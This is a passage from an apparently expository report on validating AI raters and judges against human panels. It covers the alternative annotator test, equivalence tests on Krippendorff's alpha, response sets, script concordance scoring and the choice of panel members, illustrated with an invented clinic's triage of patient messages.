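The one-sided p-value is about 0.036. This would be significant at the usual 0.05 level if there were only one clinician, but three comparisons give the assistant three chances to succeed by luck. Calderon and colleagues correct for this with a procedure by Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli. The evaluator compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as a win for the assistant, as do all smaller ones. Here all three are about 0.036, so the assistant has no wins and fails, because it must beat at least half of the clinicians to pass.

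| | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | −1.82 | −2.72 | −3.63 |
| p-value against each clinician | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| Clinicians beaten | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Result | Fails | Passes | Passes |

If everyone's answers stay the same, raising ε from 0.10 to 0.15 takes the assistant from beating none of the clinicians to beating all of them, with the switch at about 0.107. A failure at 0.10 also does not show that the assistant is worse than the clinicians. If the clinic doubled the sample to 200 messages and the proportions stayed the same, the p-value would fall to about 0.005 and the assistant would pass.

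### Who should set the allowance

Calderon and colleagues introduced ε because AI labels are cheaper and quicker than human ones, so slightly worse labels may be worth accepting. As a rule of thumb, they recommend 0.20 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.10 when they are crowd workers recruited online. They chose these values partly because nearly every model they tested passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with ε below 0.05. These results show the range in which the test could distinguish between the models of the time, but not how much extra disagreement is harmless.

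The rule fits the clinic badly. Because clinicians are experts, it would give the assistant the most generous allowance, 0.20, on a task where mistakes can kill. Calderon and colleagues do list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons for choosing a value, and they accept any value a researcher can reasonably justify. For urgent messages, those consequences should probably matter more than the price of a clinician's time.

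Because patients bear the risk, someone who answers for their safety should choose ε, and should do so before seeing any results. The company selling the assistant should not choose it, and the manager whose budget would benefit should not choose it alone. It helps to convert ε into cases. If the clinic receives 1,000 messages a week, an ε of 0.10 accepts up to 100 more messages a week on which a clinician would have been closer to colleagues than the assistant was. Few people would agree to that number without asking which messages they were. The clinic can also publish the result for several values of ε so that more cautious readers can use a smaller one.

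### Equivalence and Krippendorff's alpha

A third test replaces one member of a group with the AI system and measures whether the group's agreement changes. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) call this a statistical Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. They first calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of human raters. They then swap the AI system for each human in turn, recalculate alpha each time and average the results. To see how much chance affects these figures, they repeat the calculation on random samples of the items, a method called the bootstrap.

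The next step is an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that there is no important difference. It consists of two one-sided tests, one for whether alpha fell by less than a set margin and one for whether it rose by less than that margin. The AI system passes only if both are significant, so the result depends on the larger of the two p-values. To base the margin on human variation, He and colleagues calculate alpha for two separate groups of people who rated the same items and take a fraction of the difference.

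They tried the test on GPT-4o mini with 100 items from each of two datasets. In MovieLens, people had rated films from one to five, and in PolitiFact, they had judged whether politicians' statements were true. The model passed on MovieLens (p = 0.004) and failed on PolitiFact (p = 0.155). He and colleagues conclude that language models can stand in for people more easily on matters of taste than on tasks that require knowledge.

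The figures behind the p-values support this conclusion only weakly. On PolitiFact, alpha was 0.098 for the human group and 0.100 with the model included, so the model failed the test even though it barely changed average agreement. The test wasn't precise enough to establish equivalence, and treating this as evidence of a difference is the reverse of the first spine study's error. When He and colleagues replaced a person with random labels, alpha on PolitiFact fell only to 0.090, a change well inside the average margin of 0.034. Random labels also failed, but their p-value of 0.092 was closer to passing than the model's.

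The size of the group explains part of this. He and colleagues show mathematically that the effect of replacing one rater shrinks in proportion to the number of raters, and the PolitiFact group had 43 members, compared with 19 for MovieLens. Their margin is also unstable, because it can nearly vanish if two groups of people happen to have almost the same alpha. Over ten repetitions on PolitiFact, the margin averaged 0.034, with a standard deviation of 0.030. The p-value also depends partly on how many random samples the computer draws. On MovieLens it tended to fall as the number of samples rose. He and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but drawing more samples from the same ratings adds no evidence.

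*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all three designers of the alternative annotator test, keeps the idea of substitution but changes most of the details. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI system's label, and compares alpha before and after. The comparison is a one-sided, non-inferiority test, which only has to rule out a fall in alpha larger than the margin, so an AI system that raises agreement can pass. By default, the margin allows 10% more disagreement than the humans had. If the clinicians' alpha is 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, and the assistant may lower alpha by 0.03.

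Using three labels per item keeps the effect of one substitution large and lets different people label different items. The two older tests compare the AI system with named individuals, who must each have rated many items. This was a problem for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which used the alternative annotator test to check an AI judge against 288 people who had each rated only ten pairs. That was far too few for a separate t-test on each person, so the share of humans beaten was uninformative. The paper reported the AI judge's average advantage probability instead. That figure is useful for comparing AI judges, but it has no pass mark and counts ties in the AI system's favour. In the clinic's example it would be 0.85, although the assistant was strictly closer than each clinician on only 15 messages.

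### How often AI systems pass

Calderon and colleagues first applied their test to ten datasets, using six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, that companies have since replaced. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one version of the prompt. The number was eight with a plain prompt and no examples. No model passed on MT-Bench, in which experts chose the better of two conversations with a chatbot.

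Success also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed the test on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, which a doctor looking for melanoma also needs. Omoumi and Obuchowski likewise argue that a new method for scans must be interchangeable with the old one for every kind of information the old one supplied.

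Omar and colleagues used 18 newer models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that told the models to reason step by step, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed (35%). This rose to 47% when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Every model tested on restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. The humans had an alpha of 0.90 on that dataset, and replacing one label in three with a model's reduced it to 0.61 at best.

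These percentages are not directly comparable with the 2025 results because the test, the datasets and the models all changed. Neither set of results shows that a model that passes on one task will pass on another, and Omar and colleagues advise researchers to rerun the test for each task.

### Passing without good judgement

All these tests compare the AI with the human raters, so it can pass easily when the raters agree on very little. Suppose the three clinicians and the assistant all pick one of the three categories at random. Compared with each clinician, the assistant would on average match the other two better on 22 messages, equally well on 56 and worse on 22. With the recommended ε of 0.20 for experts, those counts give a p-value of about 0.002, and the assistant passes. If ε were lowered to 0.10, as Calderon and colleagues advise when agreement is poor, the assistant would fail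 on 100 messages but pass again on 200. In a narrow sense this is the right result, since one random rater can replace another without any loss.

The best defence is to measure how much the humans agree first and report it beside the result. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, random labels never passed when alpha was above 0.1. Both of He and colleagues' datasets fall below 0.2, though MovieLens, at 0.199, is very close. The threshold is still low, since the two clinicians who rarely agreed on which messages were emergencies had an alpha of 0.22 and would meet it.

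A panel with high agreement has a different weakness, because the tests reward an AI system for giving the majority answer. If the assistant had called the sore calf an emergency, it would have tied with Adams and Brown and beaten Chen. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under exact matching, a system that always gives the panel's majority answer does at least as well as every human on every item. It ties with the left-out person if that person voted with the majority, and otherwise it matches more of the others than the dissenter does. For numerical ratings, the panel's mean takes the place of the majority answer.

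Whether this is a flaw depends on what the clinic wants. If it needs one consistent answer per message and the majority is usually right, copying the majority is a good policy. Some evidence for this comes from CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs. Omar and colleagues had 45 combinations of model and prompt label them. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the less accurate ones did. But each of these photographs has a known correct label. If Chen alone has noticed that a patient's symptoms fit a rare disease, a system that copies the majority will overrule Chen, and its test result will improve. None of the tests can detect an error that the AI system shares with the whole panel.

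The test can miss rare, serious mistakes even more easily. Suppose the three clinicians agree on all 100 messages and call five of them emergencies. An assistant that never says "emergency" but otherwise matches the clinicians would be worse on five messages and tied on 95. At ε = 0.10, its p-value against each clinician is about 0.012, so it passes. The assistant in the first example, which was closer as often as it was worse, failed at the same ε. Ties reduce the variation between messages, which strengthens the evidence that an average shortfall of five messages in a hundred is within the allowance.

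Something like this happened in SummEval, a dataset in which experts rated summaries of news articles from one to five. On consistency with the article, 89% of the ratings were fives. Mistral-v3, a small model, passed on consistency because it gave fives about as often as the experts did, even though its scores hardly correlated with theirs across the whole dataset (0.12). Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered "five" would also pass.

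They suggest weighting each item by how rare its majority label is. If the clinic asks only whether each message is an emergency, the five emergencies would count as much as the other 95 messages together. The clinicians' advantage over the assistant that misses all five would rise from 0.05 to 0.50, and the assistant would fail. Weighting also makes the result less precise, because by their formula the weighted sample is worth only about 19 ordinary messages. A clinic that wants to rely on the weighted test therefore needs many more emergencies in its sample. It should also list every message that the clinicians all labeled an emergency and the assistant did not, because even a weighted average doesn't show whether the assistant told the patient to see a doctor this week or to stay at home.

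### Single experts, unequal raters and minority views

Many clinics could not get three specialists to read 100 messages. When only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues use a different comparison, checking whether the AI system or a less qualified person comes closer to the expert's answers. A clinic might have one emergency physician sort the messages and compare the assistant with three trainees. This suits a clinic that would otherwise give the rest of the work to trainees. But the method treats the physician's answers as correct, and weak trainees make the assistant look good. Calderon and colleagues admit that their procedure cannot fully prevent this, so readers need to know who the trainees were.

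When raters differ in skill, the evaluator can give each a quality weight. The test uses the weights twice, giving the AI system more credit both for matching a better rater and for beating one. If Adams had a weight of two and the others one each, the assistant could pass by beating Adams alone, because that would give it two of the four points. Without weights, one win out of three would not be enough. The weights may come from a qualification test or from the researchers' own opinion of the raters. Relying on their own opinion gives the researchers another way to influence the result, so they should fix the weights in advance, as with ε.

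Quality weights can also protect minority views. When raters judge whether a message is offensive, a single rater from the group it targets may notice what the others miss. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to such raters or to the items they flag. Omar and colleagues propose running the test separately within each group of raters. They tried this on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, using 13 overlapping groups based on age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the test drew raters from the whole pool. Of these, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed among Latinx raters. Testing by group requires at least three labels per item from every group tested, which few datasets have.

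## How can a test accept more than one answer?

Using the majority answer as the label discards every other answer the panel gave. At the invented clinic, any two of the five clinicians agree on 78 of the 100 messages on average. That would happen if all five agreed on 55 messages, split four to one on 25 and split three to two on 20. Majority labels would then discard 65 of the clinicians' 500 answers, spread over 45 messages.

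The assistant matched the majority on 80 of the 100 messages. Suppose that one or two clinicians also gave the assistant's answer on 13 of the 20 misses, and that nobody on the panel gave its answer on the other seven. A score of 80 treats all 20 misses alike. If the clinic accepted any answer that at least one clinician gave, the score would rise to 93. But then one clinician who mistakenly picked "self-care" for chest pain would make that answer acceptable, while an answer that all five would have accepted as a second choice would still count as wrong. The clinic can't learn about second choices if each clinician gives only one answer, so it needs response sets, which list every answer a clinician would accept.

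### Asking for every reasonable option

A rater may find more than one rating reasonable or correct, a condition that Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proposes collecting a response set from each rater, meaning every rating they find reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. They study AI judges, but their reasoning applies to any task with a fixed list of answers.

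An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), gives a formula that connects response sets to forced choices:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters who would give each response set if they considered the item carefully. E holds the probabilities of error, such as the chance that a hurried rater overlooks an option. F holds the probability that a rater picks each option when several seem right. The result, O, is the share of forced-choice answers that each option receives, and evaluators usually see only O.

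For the woman with the sore calf, suppose one clinician would accept only "emergency", one only "doctor this week", and three either answer. Nobody makes an error, so E has no effect. When the three have to choose one answer, two pick "emergency" to be safe.

| Response set | Share of panel (θ) | Goes to "emergency" | Goes to "doctor this week" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
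| Both | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Doctor this week only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Each option appears in four of the five response sets, so the clinicians accept the two answers equally often. The forced choices reproduce the three-to-two split in favor of "emergency" only because of how the three clinicians who accept both answers broke the tie.

We can add errors in the same way. Suppose that, in a large group with the same shares, a tenth of the clinicians who would accept both options overlook "doctor this week". The share who record only "emergency" then rises from 0.20 to 0.26, and the forced-choice share for "emergency" rises from 0.60 to 0.62.

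The calculation does not work in reverse. If three clinicians accepted only "emergency" and two accepted only "doctor this week", the forced choices would also be 60% and 40%, but the clinicians would really disagree. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, evaluators can recover the response sets from forced-choice answers only if the form has a separate option for every possible set. A yes-or-no question can meet this condition with a third option, "maybe", which raters must choose whenever both answers seem reasonable. The clinic's three categories can form seven sets, so tick boxes would be easier. Letting raters mark every reasonable answer can also save money. In simulations, AI judges selected using one such rating per item did as well as those selected using three forced-choice ratings per item.

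Someone still has to decide how many raters must accept an option for it to pass. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy choice. Both answers about the calf pass at 50%. A 20% cutoff would also let "self-care" pass if only one clinician ticked it. The clinic could reasonably require four out of five clinicians to accept the less urgent of two options, because wrongly recommending that option is harder to undo than wrongly recommending the more urgent one.

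Response sets also depend on how raters interpret "reasonable". One clinician may tick every option short of negligence, while another ticks only options nearly as good as the best. The instructions need to define the term, preferably with examples, or the panel's sets will partly reflect how generous each clinician is.

### How forced choice selects the wrong judge

Suppose the clinic wants an AI judge to check whether each of the assistant's 100 answers is safe. On 60 answers, the clinicians accept only "yes". On the other 40, they find "yes" and "no" equally reasonable, but say "no" out of caution when they must choose.

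Judge A finds the same options reasonable as the clinicians do, but it says "yes" whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, so it matches their forced choices on 60 answers. Judge B says "no" to the 40 uncertain answers and also to 20 that are plainly safe, so it matches on 80. An evaluator who relies on forced choices would pick judge B, even though the clinicians would reject 20 of its verdicts and none of judge A's.

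The clinic might not want judge A's lenient verdicts either. But if it asks judge A for response sets, it learns which 40 answers are uncertain and can send them to a clinician. Judge B's verdicts do not separate the uncertain answers from the safe ones that it rejected.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with nine commercial language models on 11 real rating tasks. In the final version of their paper, they report that standard validation with forced-choice ratings selected AI judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by their response-set method. The main cause was that people and models differ in which answer they choose when more than one seems reasonable.

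A case study in the earlier version compared five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Small, on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The dataset contained only forced choices, and one option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how many of the people who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic". They then checked how often each model would have matched the raters' decisions about which comments to suppress.

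When they assumed that 30% would have accepted "toxic", plain agreement with the majority picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the same decision as the raters on 55% of comments. Mistral Small would have matched them on 84%, and the response-set measure picked a model within five points of that. But when they assumed that nobody would have accepted "toxic", the response-set measure picked Mistral Small, which now matched the raters on only 6% of comments, compared with 61% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Which method worked better therefore depended on a number that was not in the dataset. Evaluators who want to use response sets have to collect them, because guessing them from old forced-choice data can lead to picking a worse model.

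### Partial credit in medical exams

The script concordance test, which medical educators have used for decades, gives credit for more than one answer. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, then adds a piece of information. The examinee rates how the new information changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, and the credit for each answer is the number of panel members who gave it divided by the number who gave the most common answer.

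Suppose the diagnosis is a blood clot in the sore calf, and the new information is that the calf is also swollen. Of ten clinicians, six answer +1, three answer +2 and one answers 0. An examinee who answers +1 gets full credit (6/6). An answer of +2 earns 0.5 (3/6), an answer of 0 earns about 0.17 (1/6), and any other answer earns nothing.

A typical expert does not score 100% on such a test. If a clinician from the same population took this question, the expected score would be:

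0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 ≈ 0.77

On a script concordance test, anyone who always gives the panel's most common answer gets full marks and scores higher than nearly every member of the panel. The alternative annotator test has the same property. A script concordance score therefore means little without experienced doctors' scores on the same questions.

If five clinicians answer −1 and five answer +1, both answers earn full credit, while 0, the panel's average, earns none. If half the panel misread a laboratory result, the scoring rewards examinees who made the same mistake.

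The test can also reward people for avoiding the ends of the scale. An answer of 0 or +1 has neighbours on both sides and can earn credit from clinicians who lean either way, but +2 has a neighbour on only one side. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage made this criticism in *Medical Education* in 2013. They reanalysed the results of an earlier test and found that examinees could have raised their scores considerably by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who used the scale as intended.

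Bernard Charlin and the test's other developers defend partial credit by arguing that experienced doctors often interpret the same evidence differently, so a single correct answer would misrepresent their practice. This is a good reason to accept more than one answer, but it doesn't address the advantage of choosing answers in the middle of the scale. Test designers can reduce that advantage by including enough questions on which most of the panel chose −2 or +2. They can also publish the score that someone would get by answering 0 to every question.

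Response sets have a similar weakness. "Doctor this week" sits between the clinic's other two categories, so clinicians will often tick it as a second choice. An assistant that gave this answer to every patient might be marked acceptable on 60 of 100 messages without reading any of them. The clinic should calculate this baseline before it decides that a score of 80 or 90 is good.

### How language models have scored

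McCoy and colleagues turned the script concordance test into a benchmark for language models in their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* The benchmark has 750 questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. Across the datasets, 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) had answered the questions. Of the four models in the preprint, GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%.

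The version that McCoy and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 covered ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the study, gives these scores for five of them:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All five models in the table date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their makers have since replaced them, so the scores are poor evidence of what current systems can do.

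The models also chose −2 and +2 too often, a pattern that McCoy and colleagues call overconfidence. The scoring rule may exaggerate the effect of this pattern on their scores. In the example of the swollen calf, a model that answers +2 instead of +1 has judged the direction correctly but loses half the credit. The model may use "much more likely" for a milder change than the clinicians do. Changing every −2 to −1 and every +2 to +1, then scoring the models again, would help check this. If their scores rose to the doctors' level, much of the gap would come from how the models use the scale.

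But this cannot explain another of McCoy and colleagues' findings, that the models also failed to recognise when new information should not change how likely a diagnosis is. A model that answers +2 when most of the panel answers 0 has misjudged whether the information matters at all. This kind of error could lead the clinic's assistant to send a patient to hospital because of an irrelevant detail.

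PcMED Project's summary also suggests that training models to explain their thinking step by step might make them less flexible when the evidence is uncertain. The scores give this idea mixed support. The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview did worse than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, but o3, which is one, did best.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark built from the records of real emergency patients. It contains 194 cases with 787 questions in the style of the script concordance test. Each case has three to five possible diagnoses, and the evidence arrives in stages, so a model has to revise several diagnoses together. Emergency physicians contributed 2,555 annotations, though most are repeated judgements of the same questions by a few doctors.

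Two attending physicians rated each step independently and gave exactly the same answer 52.6% of the time. A third physician settled the disagreements, and the agreed answer became the gold label, so on nearly half of the judgements the gold label differs from the answer of at least one of the two attending physicians. *ER-Reason* thus uses the questions of the script concordance test but not its scoring. Mehandru and colleagues note that another study found 54% exact agreement between physicians who scored diagnoses from emergency notes.

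Mehandru and colleagues give partial credit for near misses by using a weighted kappa, in which the penalty grows with the distance between two answers. If the label is +2, a model that answers +1 receives a quarter of the penalty for answering −2. This is reasonable for near misses, but it measures distance from one answer and ignores how many doctors gave the same answer as the model. If the two physicians said +1 and +2 and the third settled on +2, a model that answered +1 would lose credit even though an attending physician gave the same answer. The traditional scoring would avoid this, but it needs a larger panel, which Mehandru and colleagues decided against because of the expertise and work involved.

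*ER-Reason* also includes a task much like the clinic's, in which models rate from one to five how urgently a patient needs care. DeepSeek R1 matched the rating in the patient's record about 61% of the time. Each record holds only one rating, so this figure does not show how many of the remaining answers a second physician would have accepted.

### One acceptable answer or the whole spread

Evaluators who keep the panel's disagreement can use it to test two claims. A range claim is that the AI system's answer to each item is one the panel would accept. A distribution claim is that a set of the AI system's answers has the same spread as the panel's. For example, ten answers about the swollen calf would include about six +1s, three +2s and one 0.

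An assistant can satisfy either claim without the other. If it always answers "doctor this week" for the sore calf, it stays within the range, since four out of five clinicians accept that answer. But its spread is wrong, because it never answers "emergency", which 60% of the panel chose. Another assistant might answer "emergency" on 60% of runs and "doctor this week" on 40%. Its spread would match the panel's exactly, but two patients who sent identical messages could get different advice for no medical reason.

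The range claim is therefore more useful for an assistant that has to give each patient one answer. It also offers some protection against the panel's mistakes. If one clinician in ten picks "self-care" by accident, an assistant that reproduces the panel's spread will repeat the mistake in a tenth of cases, but a 50% cutoff would exclude it.

The distribution claim matters when the AI system is supposed to show how a group of people would divide, as in a simulated expert panel. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

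D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of answer x in the two distributions, and D is zero if they match. If the panel splits 60/40 and the AI system 50/50, D is 0.02 with natural logarithms. If the AI system splits 90/10, D rises to 0.31. Swapping P and Q changes 0.31 to 0.23, so evaluators have to say which direction they used. The direction can also change which model is selected. In the toxicity case study, when Guerdan and colleagues assumed that nobody who chose the combined option would also have accepted "toxic", the selected model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one direction and Mistral Small in the other.

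An AI system can match a panel's forced choices without understanding which answers the panel finds acceptable. The same 60/40 split can come from clinicians who mostly accept both answers or from clinicians who each accept only one. To test whether the system can tell these two cases apart, an evaluator must compare response sets, which include every answer a respondent accepts. The evaluator also needs enough raters to estimate the spread of opinion, because a three-to-two split among five people could easily come from an evenly divided population.

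### Which disagreements to keep

Only some disagreements between raters should widen the range of acceptable answers. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, suggest deciding this separately for each criterion. Their main example is an AI system that writes notes of medical visits. A doctor has told the patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and clinicians check whether the note includes that instruction. If two clinicians disagree, one of them has made an error, because the note either includes the instruction or doesn't. The evaluators should find out who is right and compare the AI judge's answer with the correct one.

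Clinicians can also disagree about whether the note is complete enough, and both sides may have good reasons. Abou Mrad and colleagues would keep that disagreement as information. The evaluators would then claim only that the AI judge's ratings fall within the range of the clinicians' ratings, and they would report where in that range. An AI judge whose ratings always match those of the most lenient clinician is within the range, but a hospital would want to know about that leniency before using it.

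This distinction fits the formula of Guerdan and colleagues quite well, with errors in E and genuine differences of judgement in θ. In their simulations, rater error had less effect than forced choice on which AI judge came out best, even when raters made errors 30% of the time, because human mistakes tend to lower all the judges' scores together. But their model assumes that every rater has the same error rate. If one clinician always works at the end of a night shift, their errors will follow their habits and may look like a considered minority view.

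The clinic's question, how urgent a message is, mixes facts with judgement. Suppose two clinicians choose "doctor this week" for the sore calf. One overlooked the long flight, and the other noticed it but thought a clot unlikely. Only the first made an error. The clinic could point out the flight to both and ask them to reconsider. A clinician who then switches to "emergency" had made a mistake, and one who keeps the original answer probably holds a different view of the risk. The clinic could also ask two separate questions: which warning signs the message mentions, and how urgent it is. It could then decide which answers about warning signs are correct and keep the full range of answers about urgency.

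Some judgements about urgency also have only one acceptable answer. Mehandru and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, underrated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. Critics objected that the study's exam-style questions differ from how people really use such chatbots, which is a fair reason to doubt the 52% figure. But a two-day wait is still unacceptable for a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis. If a clinician on the panel chose that option, the clinic should treat it as an error.

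The person who sorts disagreements into errors and defensible differences has a lot of influence over the result. A company could call every awkward disagreement defensible, widening the range of accepted answers until its assistant passes. Abou Mrad and colleagues want evaluators to state how they treat disagreement for each criterion, decide in advance how to adjudicate it, and keep the original ratings. They describe their detailed requirements as proposals that still need testing, but keeping the original ratings takes almost no effort and lets other people redo the analysis.

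They also ask evaluators to report whether different defensible labels would change the conclusions. In one audit they cite, an AI auditor flagged possible problems in transcripts of 124 consultations. Three academic urologists then reviewed the transcripts using the same guidelines, and they reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgement served as the standard. The clinic can check for this by scoring its assistant against each of the five clinicians separately. If the assistant passes against three of them and fails against two, a single average would hide that disagreement.

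Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for cases on which the clinicians agreed and cases on which they split. In the example at the start of this section, the assistant's answer matched at least one clinician's on all 45 split messages. The seven answers that matched no clinician's were all on messages where the panel was unanimous, so the clinic should read those seven first. It should also review a random sample of the messages on which the assistant and all five clinicians agreed, because they may all have made the same mistake.

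## Who should sit on the panel, and how many people are needed?

Every score the invented clinic has calculated so far depends on the same five clinicians. Five others might have sorted the 100 messages differently, and five patients might have disagreed with both groups. The clinic has to decide whose judgement it wants before it decides how many people to ask, because a larger panel drawn from the wrong group would only give a more precise estimate of that group's judgement.

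### Experts, the public and patients

Experts can judge whether an answer fits the evidence. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that a novice may judge medical advice by its tone or length, whereas a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right. Most of the team work for Forum AI, which builds AI judges from experts' standards, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But they also cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued in 2009 that expert intuition is valid only when situations contain learnable regularities and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A clinician who sorts messages all day gets practice but may lack feedback, because they may never hear what happened to the patients who stayed at home.

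Experience alone does not guarantee sound judgement. In *Concordance among experts in assessing apical mucosal preservation during holmium laser enucleation*, six surgeons watched 60 video segments of a laser operation on the prostate and rated whether the operator had fully, partly or not at all preserved a particular area of lining. They agreed little, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18. Their majority verdict also poorly predicted which patients would be continent six weeks later, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction.

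Ordinary people can say what the public would accept, as juries do in negligence trials. Regulators of self-driving cars commission research on the same question. Lay panelists can't judge whether a sore calf might be a blood clot, but they can show the clinic how people understand the assistant's advice. The clinic should know, for example, if half the panel think that "doctor this week" means the problem can wait until Friday.

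Patients can say what the consequences of an answer would mean to them. The Hand Formula, B < PL, shows how their judgement differs from a clinician's. For the woman with the sore calf, P is the probability of a clot, L is the harm if the assistant's advice delays treatment, and B is the burden of a night in the emergency department. Clinicians are the right people to estimate P, which they might put at 2%. A patient who considers the delay 100 times as bad as a wasted night would want to go whenever P is above 1%. Another, who has nobody to look after her children, might consider it only 20 times as bad and want to go only above 5%. At 2%, the first patient would want to go and the second would not, though both accept the clinicians' estimate.

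A mixed panel can cover all these questions, but pooling its votes can mislead. Suppose 80% of clinicians and 30% of patients would accept an answer. About 70% of a panel with eight clinicians and two patients would accept it, compared with about 40% of a panel with two clinicians and eight patients. If an answer needs 50% to pass, the verdict depends on how the seats are divided between the groups. The clinic would do better to ask each group the question it can answer and report each group's results separately.

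*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* divided the work in a similar way, though everyone on its panel was a clinician. It tested AI answers about surgery for hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis. Seven senior paediatric urologists judged from experience whether the answers were safe, and a less senior colleague checked the answers against European guidelines.

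### How the choice changes the verdict

Choosing a profession does not settle whose judgment within it should be the standard. Misrai and colleagues' audit of 124 urology consultations, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 and cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, used three reviewers, all academic urologists. Their agreement on the AI auditor's flags was only slight to fair, so the auditor's apparent accuracy depended on which urologist it was compared with.

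Experts may agree more when they share a background. Among the six prostate surgeons, kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.07 to 0.44 and was highest between surgeons who had trained at the same institution. The evidence is thin, since six people form only 15 pairs, but it is a reason not to recruit the whole panel from one hospital. Members of such a panel might agree well because they learned the same habits.

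Experts can also disagree on principle. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) analysed experts' ratings of AI mental health responses. Only about 27% of the variation in the ratings reflected differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement between raters and measurement error. The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, alpha was −0.203, worse than chance. The study attributes this to different clinical frameworks and different views of what an AI system should do. A panel from one clinical school would probably have agreed much more, but a panel from another school might have reached the opposite verdict.

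The same problem arises with lay raters from different social groups. On DICES-350, three models passed Omar and colleagues' test with the whole pool of raters but failed it among Latinx raters. All 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, so the result cannot be due to some groups having seen harder ones. A larger dataset, D3code, contains judgements by 4,309 people of different ages and genders in 21 countries of how offensive 4,554 items are.

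Both datasets let evaluators check whether a verdict holds in each group, which they can't do with a single majority label. If a group makes up a tenth of the pool, the majority label will usually stay the same even if everyone in that group objects to an answer. The clinic should therefore check who its patients are before it recruits a patient panel. It also needs several members from each group whose view matters, because one older patient cannot speak for all older patients.

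### Running the panel

Goldfarb and colleagues mostly separate the people who write the standard from the people who apply it. Senior practitioners, such as former hospital leaders, judge the same AI outputs and explain their reasoning in interviews. A small internal group turns the interviews into written rules with rating scales, then refines them on concrete examples. A largely different pool of experts then applies the rules without seeing one another's ratings. If these experts agree, the rules are probably clear, but if only the people who wrote the rules can apply them consistently, the rules leave out part of the standard.

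Goldfarb and colleagues tried this on AI answers about the news. Pairs of experts reached an alpha of 0.83 when they classified the sources that the answers cited, and 0.72 when they judged political neutrality. The target was 0.67, but the 95% interval for neutrality ran from 0.60 to 0.83, so the true figure could be below the target. The team also revises the rules when experts disagree, which can raise alpha without making the rules better. They acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different labels.

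Raters also need practice. *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability*, a study of five chatbots' answers about bladder pain, had three senior urologists first rate a separate set of questions and discuss how to apply the scales and safety criteria. These practice ratings did not count, and the urologists worked independently from then on. Discussing the real questions would have made their later agreement look better than it was.

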